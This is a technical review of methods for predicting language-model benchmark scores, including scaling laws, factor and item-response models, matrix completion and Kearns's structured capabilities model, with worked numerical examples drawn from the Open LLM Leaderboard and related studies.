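# Does separating model scale from capability improve the prediction of benchmark scores?

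## Scale, capability and ways to test a prediction

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. A language model's score on it is usually the share of questions it answers correctly, between 0 and 1. Developers use these scores to compare designs, and regulators have begun to use them too. The European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the tools for deciding whether a general-purpose model carries systemic risk (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). Training a large model is expensive, and running every model on every test also costs money, so many people want forecasts of scores that nobody has measured yet.

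A forecast of a model's benchmark score can use the resources that went into the model or its scores on other benchmarks. Several recent methods use both and connect them through an unobserved quantity, capability. Their designers disagree about how size and capability should relate, and in particular about whether treating them as separate quantities improves forecasts.

### Scale, and why it raises scores

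Scale means the observable resources behind a model. Parameter count is the number of adjustable weights in the network, the "8B" or "70B" in many models' names. Training tokens are the words and word fragments of text on which the developers trained it. Training compute is the total arithmetic involved, in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Developers rarely publish that total, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, use a common approximation:

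C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the weights should change. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, as does a model with 80 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. The second model is ten times larger but uses the same compute, so it matters whether a study measures scale by parameters or by compute.

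During training a model practises one task, predicting the next token of a text, and its error on that task (the loss) falls smoothly as scale grows. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, give the usual form of the relationship as

L ≈ E + A / N^a + B / D^b

where researchers estimate the constants from data and E is the error that no amount of scale removes. More parameters shrink the middle term and more tokens shrink the last one, each with diminishing returns. Extra parameters do little for a model with far too few tokens, because the last term stays large.

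The link between a lower loss and a higher benchmark score is less exact. According to Kearns, the two are linked because text on the internet records people arguing, calculating and recalling facts, so a network that predicts such text better also gets better at reproducing the results. But models with similar compute can score very differently. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, attribute this to the choice of training data, the release date and post-training, the further training that turns a raw network into a usable assistant. They often found that a raw network with more compute scored below one with less.

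### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Most of the evidence comes from one public source, the Open LLM Leaderboard, which was started in 2023 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models. Its staff had tried to reproduce published scores and mostly failed, because developers had released no code or had tuned the test conditions to favor their models. The company therefore ran every model on the same questions, in the same order, with the same software. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1* lists the six original benchmarks: ARC (school science), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), MMLU (57 subjects, from law to computer science), TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems).

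Version 2 replaced these in June 2024. Hugging Face explained in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, that some had probably trained on test questions or close copies, and that MMLU contained mistakes. The six new benchmarks were MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU with ten options per question), GPQA (doctoral-level science questions), MuSR (reasoning over long stories), the hardest level of MATH (competition problems), IFEval (following explicit instructions) and BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH (23 tasks ranging from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm). Version 2 closed on 13 March 2025 with results for 4,576 models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. According to Kearns, its creators said they closed it because the six benchmarks did not cover the reasoning and agentic abilities on which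 newer models were improving.

The Leaderboard is unusually well suited to this question because its models were tested under identical conditions and have known parameter counts. However, it covers only open models, none later than March 2025, and many of its entries are closely related. Community members fine-tuned or merged popular models, and Hugging Face describes some entries as the product of more than 20 such steps in succession. Ilić and Gignac, who applied methods from human intelligence testing to version 1, began with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. The thousands of entries therefore provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would, and a random split into fitting data and test data would put near copies on both sides.

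### Owen's logistic law

The historical baseline for forecasting is a law that Owen published in 2024. It predicts a benchmark score from the logarithm of compute, or of size, and from nothing else. Loss can take any positive value, but a score cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, so Owen passed log scale through an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α + β log C), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Statisticians call σ a link function. The constant α fixes where the curve rises and β how steeply. As written, the curve falls towards 0 for very small models, whereas blind guessing on a four-option test earns 0.25. Owen dealt with this by subtracting the chance score before fitting and adding an offset. Kearns, and also Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, write the correction more neatly, with a floor g at the chance level:

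score = g + (1 − g) × σ(α + β log C)

As an example, assume that a benchmark has four options, so g = 0.25, and that the curve is fitted to the natural logarithm of parameter count, with a slope of 1 and a midpoint at 10 billion parameters. A model of that size has σ = 0.5 and a predicted score of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. At 1 billion parameters, σ is 1/11 and the predicted score is 0.32. At 100 billion, σ is 10/11 and the predicted score is 0.93. Increasing the size to 1 trillion parameters would add only 0.06, because the score is already close to its maximum of 1.

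Such a law needs only one number about a model, which the developer knows before training begins. However, it gives the same forecast for any two models of equal scale, regardless of who trained them or how well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes Owen's result as moderate predictability, and Kearns's refit on newer data supports this. Kearns used parameter count as the measure of scale and fitted the curve to 4,395 Leaderboard models on each of 19 BBH subtasks. Parameter count accounted for between 12% of the variation in scores (on a puzzle about who is lying) and 52% (on a task about joke versions of names). Some of the remaining variation may reflect training tokens, which parameter count does not capture.

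Zhang and colleagues still use a logistic curve in log compute, with a floor, but they fit it to the upper edge of the scores that models reach at a given compute instead of trying to place every model on it.

### Capability as an unobserved factor

A forecaster who knows nothing about a model's size can still exploit the fact that good scores go together. Across Kearns's 19 subtasks the average rank correlation between one subtask and another was 0.64. Psychologists met the same pattern in human test results long ago, and the tool they developed for it is the factor model:

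b = Lf + e

In this equation, b is the list of one model's scores on p benchmarks, and f is a shorter list of k capabilities. L is a table of loadings, the weights for how strongly each benchmark depends on each capability, and e is a list of p errors, one for each benchmark. Each score is therefore a weighted sum of a few capabilities plus an error specific to that benchmark.

Suppose three benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 on a single capability, with scores and capability measured in standard deviations from the average. A model whose capability is 1 should score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. If it scores 1.1, 0.7 and 0 instead, the errors are +0.2, −0.1 and −0.3. An awkward answer format, leaked questions, a faulty answer key or noise could produce errors like these.

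Researchers cannot observe f or L directly, so they estimate them by looking for values that reproduce the correlations among the scores. A label such as "reasoning" is the researcher's interpretation of the loadings. The data also do not determine a unique set of capabilities. Cai and colleagues point out that, without further constraints, mixing the capabilities together and adjusting the loadings to match gives an equally good fit. To address this, they tie each capability to an anchor benchmark that measures only that capability.

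Ruan and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA), which gives a similar-looking result. It finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, then the next such sum at right angles to it, and so on, and the analyst keeps the first few. PCA has no error term for each benchmark, so Kearns describes it as a factor model with e set to zero. Dropping the later components leaves a remainder, but the analyst never estimates how much of a benchmark's variation belongs to that benchmark alone. If the wording of one test affects its scores, a factor model can assign that variation to the test's error, whereas under PCA it may affect the capability estimates. PCA's practical advantage is that its capabilities are simple arithmetic on observed scores, which Ruan and colleagues consider the more robust choice.

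### What separation can mean

Neither of these methods uses model size. Researchers have added or removed it in ways that differ enough that a finding about one does not carry over to the others. A hypothetical model illustrates the difference. It has 8 billion parameters and scores 0.70 on a benchmark where a curve like Owen's gives 0.60.

One procedure is to subtract the score predicted from size and keep the remainder, here 0.10. Kearns did this for all 19 subtasks, using each subtask's fitted curve, and the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for part of the agreement among subtasks, but much of the agreement remains after removing it. The remainder still includes the effects of training tokens, data quality and post-training, so it is not a pure measure of capability. To predict a score from the remainder, one has to add the size curve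 back.

Size can also serve as an input to capability:

capability = w × log N + u

where w is the effect of size and u is whatever else makes this particular model better or worse. Kearns's structured capabilities model has this form. Capability still rises with size here, but size does not determine it. The extra 0.10 pushes up the estimate of u mainly if the model also beats expectations on related benchmarks. If it does not, most of the 0.10 goes into the benchmark's own error.

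The remaining approach uses model families, such as Llama 3, whose members share architecture, data and training recipe but differ in size. Ruan, Maia Polo, Cai and their colleagues all let each family have its own efficiency in turning resources into capability. If the other models in the 8-billion-parameter model's family also score above the curve, the family's estimated efficiency rises, and so does the forecast for its next model. In contrast, u applies to only one model and is unknown until that model has been tested on some benchmarks.

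### Four tests of a forecast

How much separating scale from capability helps depends on what the forecaster knows about the target. The tests in the literature fall into four groups, from easiest to hardest.

| Test | Known about the target | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out task, known models | Scale, family, scores on other benchmarks | Scores on the new task, at least for the stronger models |
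| Larger model of a known family | Intended scale, scores of smaller siblings | Any score of the target itself |
| Wholly new family | Scale | Any score of the target or its siblings |
| Models released later | Scale, sometimes an older family | How training methods have changed since the fit |

Studies usually report either the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average gap between predicted and actual scores, or the mean squared error (MSE), which squares each gap before averaging and so gives large errors more weight. Gaps of 0.02 and 0.10, for instance, give an MAE of 0.06 and an MSE of 0.0052. These figures are not comparable across studies. Kearns, for example, computes MSE after converting the scores to an unbounded scale, where errors can exceed 1.

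Kearns's experiment is an example of the held-out task. It hides one BBH subtask at a time and estimates every model's capabilities from the other 18. It then fits the hidden subtask's loadings to the lowest 80% of its scores and predicts the top 20%, so the forecast has to extrapolate to higher scores. The prediction is much easier because each target model already has scores on 18 other tests in the same multiple-choice format.

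That help disappears when the target is a larger member of a known family. Maia Polo and colleagues try to forecast the scores of such a model, for example one with 70 billion parameters, from smaller models in the same family before anyone has trained it. Ruan and colleagues note that open families typically come in only three to five sizes, too few to fit a reliable curve for each family separately. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore assume that families differ only in their starting level and that added resources have the same effect in every family, so testing one smaller model is enough.

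For a wholly new family, the forecaster has no data from related models and has to assume a typical efficiency. In the model of Cai and colleagues, family effects vary around zero, so the prediction for an unknown family starts from the average, with wide uncertainty. Owen's law is unaffected because it never uses family information. Much also depends on what counts as new. Cai and colleagues sort 285 models into 170 families by treating a fine-tuned version as a separate family from its base model, so a "new" family may be closely related to one already in the data. Maia Polo and colleagues also separate the two versions, but when one of them is the target, they remove the other from the fitting data.

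Testing predictions on later releases adds a problem, because training methods keep changing. Zhang and colleagues divided the Leaderboard's models into four periods, fitted their curves on one period and checked them on the next. They also tested 2,400 open models that the Leaderboard had never included, released from April 2024 to March 2026, including models from the new Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS families. They predict the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute stay below. A curve can predict that boundary accurately and still predict the score of any single model beneath it poorly. A late release can also belong to an old family, and Zhang and colleagues plot old and new families separately for the MATH problems. Ruan and colleagues guarded against hindsight by publishing their fitted laws in advance and committing to check them against future models.

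## The case for estimating capability from scores alone

If benchmark scores correlate strongly enough, a forecaster can use a few known scores to predict the rest without knowing the model's size. Evidence of such correlations goes back to 2023, when Burnell and colleagues analyzed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, Stanford University's public collection of evaluations. They found three underlying factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling.

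*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes several later studies that also reduced many benchmarks to a few dimensions. In 2023, Ye and colleagues found that scores on the BIG-bench collection were more than 95% predictable. Ilić and Gignac found that a single factor explained 85% of the variance among their 591 models, although researchers dispute what that factor is. In 2025, Burnham found a general capability plus a second component nicknamed "Claudiness", because Anthropic's Claude models tend to be strong at coding but weaker at vision and mathematics.

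Size can matter under this argument, as long as it affects scores only through capability. A good estimate of capability then leaves size with little to add. Suppose that capability has a variance of 1 across models, that knowing a model's size removes half of that variance, and that each score measures capability with an independent error of variance 0.25. With no scores, the remaining variance is 1 for a forecaster who ignores size and 0.5 for one who uses it. After one score, it is 0.20 and 0.17. After five, it is 0.048 and 0.045, so knowing the size gives almost no advantage. Real benchmarks share some of their errors, for instance when two tests use the same answer format, so it would take more scores to make size redundant.

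### One capability per model

The simplest version of the approach gives each model a single number. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, developed it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). They wanted to compare models over many years. Individual benchmarks can't be used for this because models soon reach the maximum score and developers move on to harder tests. Epoch AI now applies the same method to continuously updated data in its Epoch Capabilities Index, with the numbers rescaled.

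The method predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is a slope that shows how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 0.5. The curve has the same S shape as Owen's law, but C_m, which the researchers estimate from scores, replaces the logarithm of compute. The equation contains no release date either.

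On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has a capability of 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the predicted scores are σ(4 × −0.23) = 0.28 for GPT-4o and σ(4 × 0.65) = 0.93 for GPT-5.

The researchers fitted all the unknowns together, by least squares, to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairs, but the researchers could still compare two models with no benchmark in common as long as other models connected their benchmarks. For this reason they kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave all predictions unchanged, so they fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of the Winogrande benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1.

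The researchers tested predictions with ten-fold cross-validation, hiding a tenth of the scores at a time and predicting them from the rest. The MSE was 0.0098, a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Replacing the S-shaped link function with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1 gave an MSE of 0.0095, so the function's exact shape made little difference.

Some prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A single capability estimate cannot represent such specialization, and using size to make it more precise would not help, because each model would still have the same estimate for both tests.

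The capability estimates also predicted models' time horizons, which were not used in the fit. A time horizon, as measured by Kwa and colleagues, is how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. The Epoch researchers fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of these models and checked it on the others. The line explained 85% of the variance, compared with 75% for scores on GPQA Diamond (a subset of the GPQA science questions) and a median of 62% across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

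The method's forecasts of future models are less direct. They predict the capability of the best model at a given time, and a forecaster would still need a benchmark's difficulty and slope to turn that into a score. The researchers took the models that had been the most capable at their release and fitted a straight line to their capabilities over time. It rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). They then repeated the exercise as if it were September 2024, a deliberately unfavorable date. The line slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived just afterwards. When the researchers added the sparse data from before 2023, the estimated growth fell to 0.42 units a year and the underestimate became larger.

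### Completing a matrix of scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos ask the more practical question of how well one can predict all of a new model's scores from any few of them. They arranged public scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first version had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of its cells were filled. They merged near-duplicate versions of models and benchmarks, since one version would make another trivially easy to predict, and then dropped rows and columns with few entries. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 scores filling 23.3% of the cells.

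Filling the gaps in a table of models' benchmark scores is called matrix completion. Streaming services face the same problem when they predict how a viewer would rate a film from other ratings. The problem can be solved if the table has low rank. In a table of rank 2, each model and each benchmark can be described by two numbers, and a model's score on a benchmark is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers.

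Zeng and Papailiopoulos offer two kinds of evidence that their table is close to rank 2. When they hid some scores and predicted them with tables of different ranks, rank 2 gave the lowest error. In smaller tables without gaps, two components explained between 91% and 98% of the variance. The second result is weak evidence because the gap-free tables were small. One covered 13 benchmarks but only six models, and six models can differ from their average in at most five independent directions, so two components were bound to explain a large share of the variance. The prediction test is more convincing. The researchers also ran it with the 17 newest models removed from the fitting data, predicting each one from older models and two thirds of its own scores. Rank 2 was still best on the transformed scale their method uses, although ranks 1 to 3 performed about equally well on raw scores.

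The first of the two dimensions orders models by overall strength, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second separates types of task, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web search by agents at the other.

The prediction method, BenchPress, has four steps:

1. Convert each percentage score s to log(s / (100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100.
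2. Rescale each benchmark so that its known scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Estimate each missing entry from general averages plus a rank-2 correction.
4. Reverse the first two steps to return to percentages.

The third step uses the equation

x(m, b) = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)

where u₁ and u₂ belong to the model and v₁ and v₂ to the benchmark. The offsets are the amounts by which the model's and the benchmark's averages differ from the overall average. To find the remaining numbers, the algorithm holds the benchmarks' values fixed and solves for the models' values, then does the reverse, and continues to alternate. A penalty on large values keeps the correction small where data are scarce.

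Suppose a new model's known scores average 0.8 standard deviations above those of other models. The rank-2 correction adds 0.2 for a coding benchmark because the model's profile resembles those of models that are good at coding, so the estimate is 1.0. If the benchmark has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 after the first step, this corresponds to a score of 73%, compared with 69% without the correction.

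Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 84 combinations of transformations and prediction methods by hiding half of each model's scores. BenchPress had a median absolute error of 4.63 percentage points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. Some regression methods were as accurate as BenchPress but left many scores unpredicted because too few models had taken the relevant pairs of tests. BenchPress had an error of 4.43 points on an August 2026 update with 129 models and 253 benchmarks.

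The table mixes developers' own figures with outside evaluations run under different conditions. Differences in testing software alone can change a score by more than 5 points, which is as large as the typical prediction error. Even a better method might therefore predict the scores in this table only slightly more accurately, whether or not it used model size.

### How many known scores are enough

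Each model has 31 scores on average, so hiding half of them leaves around 15. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked for the smallest useful set of benchmarks. With five benchmarks, the median error over a model's whole list of scores was 3.93 points. The five were GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (difficult expert questions), Codeforces (programming contests) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles). A cheaper set of five gave a median error of 4.55 points. The researchers chose both sets on the same table they used to measure the error, so the errors might be larger on a new table.

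A stricter test covered 27 models released between early 2025 and the arrival of GPT-5.1. For each one, the researchers fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, then gave it a few of the new model's scores, chosen at random. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

These figures exaggerate the benefit of extra scores, because the researchers counted every revealed score as a prediction with no error. For a model with 21 scores, revealing ten sets almost half of the errors to zero before BenchPress predicts anything. The result for five scores is less affected and is close to the error in the main test, but one score is clearly not enough.

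Many uses of a forecast require only knowing which of two models will score higher. When the true scores on a benchmark differed by at least 5 points, BenchPress ordered the two models correctly 92.1% of the time. When closer pairs were included, its accuracy fell to 83.8%.

The correlations behind these predictions can look stronger than they are. For 127 of 132 benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found another benchmark with a correlation of at least 0.85 in absolute value. But some pairs had only five models in common, all among the strongest available. One such pair, a test of professional work and a test of web search, had a correlation of 0.99. The researchers attribute such figures to the small, uniform sample rather than to a meaningful link between the tasks. Predictions were more accurate when a model had more known scores, when the table contained a similar model, and when the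 fitting data included recent releases.

A general-purpose method can also predict missing benchmark scores without being fitted to such scores. In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network called MatrixFormer on more than a million artificial tables with missing entries. The network treats each cell as a token, compares it with others in its row and column, and outputs a probability distribution for each missing entry. They then applied it unchanged to film ratings, economic data and language model scores. For held-out language models with 15 known scores each, it explained more variance than kernel ridge regression, a standard flexible regression method, on two collections of scores, including an earlier version of the BenchPress table. It explained less on two others, drawn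 from MMLU and from MTEB (a benchmark for text representations). These results suggest that benchmark scores share enough regularities with other tables for a network to learn them from artificial data, but that fitting a method to the scores themselves can still help.

### From two capabilities to eight

Other researchers have found more than two dimensions. In *IQ Test for LLMs*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models from 24 families on 44 tasks, with three prompt wordings per task. They fitted a factor model and kept eight capabilities, including long-document comprehension, instruction following, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. Tasks with the same format often depended on different capabilities. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests, but GPQA depended mainly on graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA on long-document comprehension.

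To place a new model, Maimon and colleagues estimate its capabilities from its scores:

f = LᵀR⁻¹b

As in the basic factor model, f stands for the capabilities, L for the loadings and b for the model's standardized scores. R is the table of correlations between tasks, and dividing by it in effect prevents two closely related tasks from counting twice. For one capability and two tasks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, the formula gives weights of 0.67 and 0.32. A model one standard deviation above average on both tasks then has an estimated capability of 0.99. Its predicted score on a third task with a loading of 0.3 is about 0.3 standard deviations above average.

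The researchers arrived at different numbers of capabilities, two and eight, partly because they chose the number in different ways. Maimon and colleagues wanted to describe the scores and required their capabilities to cover 85% of the variance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the number that best predicted hidden scores. When there are few scores per model, an additional capability can add more error to the predictions than it removes.

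The case for using scores is stronger if models differ along several dimensions. A few well-chosen scores can show that one model is better at following instructions and another at graduate-level reasoning, which a parameter count cannot show because it is a single number.

### Predicting unseen tasks from single questions

Benchmark averages leave out which questions a model answered correctly. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) makes this criticism of score completion in general, including the methods of Ruan and colleagues and of Zeng and Papailiopoulos. Using results on individual questions makes it possible to estimate capability with much less testing.

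Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They argue that the right way to judge a set of tests is by how well its results predict performance on other tasks. Their starting point is item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. Its basic equation is the same as in the Rosetta Stone method, except that difficulty and slope belong to a single question and the result is the probability of a correct answer. Their preferred version adds further capabilities:

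P(correct) = σ(α × (g + k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − δ))

Here g is the model's general capability, and θ₁ and θ₂ are two more specific capabilities. Each question has a slope α, a difficulty δ, and loadings k₁ and k₂ on θ₁ and θ₂. One factor explained almost 70% of the variance in the answers, and a comparison with random data supported up to three factors.

In each of 20 rounds, the researchers fitted the equation to 55 models and kept the other 10 for testing. They then asked each test model a few questions from some tasks and predicted its scores on the others. The procedure chose each question based on the model's answers so far. With a single capability, a question is most informative when the model has an even chance of answering correctly, since a predictable answer reveals little. With several capabilities, the procedure looks for the question that most reduces the uncertainty about the target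 tasks.

The mean absolute error across 112 held-out tasks was below 7 percentage points after 16 questions and below 6 after 128. Accounting for the length of questions and answers reduced the testing needed for an error of 7 points from 141,000 tokens to 22,000. A single capability predicted about as well as several at 16 questions, but at 128 the extra capabilities lowered the error on every task, especially in competition mathematics.

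This is strong evidence that a small sample of answers can replace a large amount of testing, but the tasks were new only to the ten test models. The researchers knew how difficult the questions were because the other 55 models had already answered them. The models were also divided at random, so closely related ones could end up in both groups. The main analysis left out reasoning models. Krumdick and colleagues checked only one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a small trial, and accuracy did not noticeably decline.

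### Size as an additional predictor

None of these prediction methods uses model size or compute as an input. Their results show how accurate predictions from scores alone can be, but not whether adding size would improve them.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses compute only after estimating the capabilities. The researchers fitted

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute in FLOPs, k is the effect of compute and b is the quality of a model's training methods. From three generations of Meta's Llama models they estimated an average k of 0.168, which means that ten times more compute raises capability by about 0.39 units. They used this to estimate how quickly training methods improve. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range from 1 to 50. They did not use the equation to predict benchmark scores.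 It does show that a capability estimated without any information about compute still rises with compute, as one would expect if scores already reflect much of what scale contributes.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found no significant relationship between a model's size and how accurately BenchPress predicted its scores (p = 0.10 for percentage errors and 0.26 for absolute errors, against a threshold of 0.01). Only 25 models had published parameter counts, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also tested whether large models are easier to predict than small ones, not whether knowing a model's size improves a prediction.

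Another experiment by Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggests that information from outside the table can help. They used GPT-5.5 to predict missing scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 3.50 points with the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.70 points without them. A name can indicate a model's size, developer and generation, but GPT-5.5 may also have reproduced published scores from its training data, so the result does not show that knowing a model's size improves prediction. They propose adding size, architecture and training data for models that resemble no other model in the table.

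One practical reason to estimate capability from scores alone is that many models' sizes are unpublished. Most of the 84 models in the BenchPress table have no published parameter count, and the developers of the proprietary models that Maimon and colleagues tested have mostly not disclosed parameter counts either. Anyone can still test these models, but a method that requires their size has to rely on guesses.

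### Models without scores

All these methods need some results from the model being predicted. In the Rosetta Stone equation, a model's capability appears only in the predictions of its own scores, so it can't be estimated without those scores. Without scores, BenchPress has no average to start from. The method of Krumdick and colleagues can still produce a number, because it starts from the average capability of the models in its fitting data and adjusts this after each answer. But before the first answer, it gives the same forecast for a model with 1 billion parameters as for one with 400 billion.

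Extrapolating the trend in capability over time avoids this problem only for the most advanced models. A developer cannot use it to predict how a small model would compare with a large one trained in the same month.

Forecasts for a model much stronger than any in the table are also difficult, even when a few of its scores are known. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that BenchPress had a median error of 4.63 points on their table, compared with 5.94 for a version of Ruan and colleagues' method. But they consider Ruan and colleagues' method better suited to predicting a stronger model's scores from weaker models when the table contains no comparable model. A developer planning such a model knows how many parameters and training tokens it will have, but cannot test it until after paying to train it.

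## The case for making model size an input to capability

Kearns proposes estimating a model's capabilities from its parameter count, then using its benchmark scores to correct that estimate. The resulting method, the structured capabilities model, combines parts of two older approaches, the factor models that psychologists use and the observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues.

### What the older approaches leave out

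Kearns's main concern is construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures what its designers intend. Someone who wants a language model to file their taxes cares whether it can do mathematics, not how it performs on one mathematics test. If two tests both measure mathematical ability, their scores should correlate with each other more strongly than with scores on a history quiz. In a factor model, both mathematics tests would load highly on the same capability, and the history quiz would load less on it.

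According to Kearns, factor models suit people because people have no equivalent of a parameter count. In language models, size affects scores on most tasks, and a factor model that omits size can account for the resulting correlations only through its capabilities. Suppose that mathematics and history scores were unrelated among models of the same size, but that larger models did better at both. The two scores would correlate across models of all sizes, and a factor model would include a capability that raises both. That capability would reflect little more than parameter count.

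Earlier studies give this argument some support. In Burnell and colleagues' analysis of 29 models, the factor they named comprehension correlated at 0.70 with log parameter count. The general factor that Ilić and Gignac found was less closely related to size, which explained 25% of its variance. These correlations are not conclusive, because a real capability that grows with size would also correlate with it. Kearns mentions two further reasons why methods designed for people may not transfer to models. Developers may release only the models that test well, and the population of models changes much faster than the human population.

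Kearns has two objections to PCA, which Ruan and colleagues use. First, they extract capabilities from the scores before compute enters the calculation. The first component captures as much variance as possible, so it includes variance due to size. Second, PCA has no error term for individual benchmarks, which Kearns expected to harm predictions on new tasks. For example, if a capability is the average of three standardized scores, a formatting problem that lowers one score by 0.6 lowers the capability by 0.2, which then lowers the forecast for every other task. A factor model can have the same problem, but it gives less weight to a benchmark with a large error of its own.

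In Kearns's model, therefore, capabilities depend on model size, as in a scaling law, and scores depend on capabilities plus an error term, as in a factor model.

### From capability to score

The first part of the model is the curve that links a capability to a score. Kearns takes it from item response theory, where psychologists call it the three-parameter logistic model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, a review of the field, trace it to work that Birnbaum published in 1968 and note that educational testing still uses it widely. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

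P(correct) = g + (1 − g) × σ(α × (θ − β))

Here θ is the test taker's capability, β and α are the question's difficulty and slope, and g is the floor at the chance level.

The formula describes a single question, but Kearns needs to predict average scores on subtasks of 146 to 750 questions. If all the questions in a subtask have the same difficulty and slope, the expected average is P(correct), so the same formula applies. Real questions vary, which can make the formula inaccurate. Suppose half of a subtask's questions have a difficulty of −2 and half a difficulty of 2, with a slope of 1 and no guessing. A model with a capability of 2 would average 0.74, whereas the formula with the middle difficulty of 0 gives 0.88. Fitting a gentler slope can close part of this gap.

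Owen's law has the same shape, with the logarithm of scale in the place of θ. Kearns wanted to put a capability there and to let size influence the capability, but found no software that could fit such a model directly. One statistics package, lavaan, can estimate the effect of size on a capability, but only with straight-line relationships between capabilities and scores. Another, mirt, can fit the curve but, to Kearns's knowledge, not the effect of size. The solution was to solve the formula for θ, convert every score with the result, and fit straight lines to the converted scores:

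x = β + (1/α) × log((s − g) / (1 − s))

In this equation, s is the observed score and x is the converted score, which has no upper or lower limit. With a slope of 1, a difficulty of 0 and four answer options, a score of 0.625 becomes 0, because it lies halfway between chance and the maximum. A score of 0.95 becomes 2.64, and a score of 0.30 becomes −2.64. BenchPress uses a similar conversion but does not subtract the chance score.

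The conversion stretches differences near both ends of the range. An increase from 0.60 to 0.62 raises x by 0.11, while an increase from 0.95 to 0.97 raises it by 0.54. An error of two percentage points therefore counts five times as much near 0.95 as near 0.60, and squaring the errors increases this difference further.

The formula is also undefined for scores at or below chance. Such scores are likely, because eight of the 19 subtasks offer only two options, and a model that guesses at random will score 0.5 or less on them about half the time. Kearns's derivation does not include a rule for these cases. Researchers could drop these scores or replace them with a value just above chance, and the choice might considerably affect the results for weak models.

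### From size to capability

The second part of the model makes each capability depend on size:

f = w log N + u

x = Lf + e

The symbols f, L and e mean the same as in the basic factor model, and N is the parameter count. Each capability has its own coefficient in w and its own remainder in u, so size can affect one capability strongly and another hardly at all.

Kearns's printed equation omits the residual term u, but the accompanying text includes it in each capability. Without this term, every capability would be a fixed multiple of log N, so all models of the same size would have identical capabilities, and the method would reduce to a separate size law for each benchmark.

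Kearns chose five capabilities by comparing the table of scores with random tables of the same size and keeping the dimensions that explained more variance than chance would produce. The loadings could take any values that fit the data. Adding size to such a model requires only five more coefficients, one for each capability.

Suppose there is a single capability and w is 0.5. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten then raises the capability by 0.5 × 2.30 = 1.15. The converted score rises by 0.92 on a benchmark with a loading of 0.8, and by 0.46 on one with a loading of 0.4. If both benchmarks have four options and the smaller model scores 0.625 on each, the larger model's expected scores are 0.79 and 0.71.

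Kearns's model is more restrictive than fitting Owen's law to each subtask, which would allow 19 unrelated slopes. Its loadings and five coefficients determine how all 19 subtasks respond to size, and the same loadings must also reproduce the correlations among scores. The restriction helps if it is roughly true, because each benchmark then provides information about how the others respond to size.

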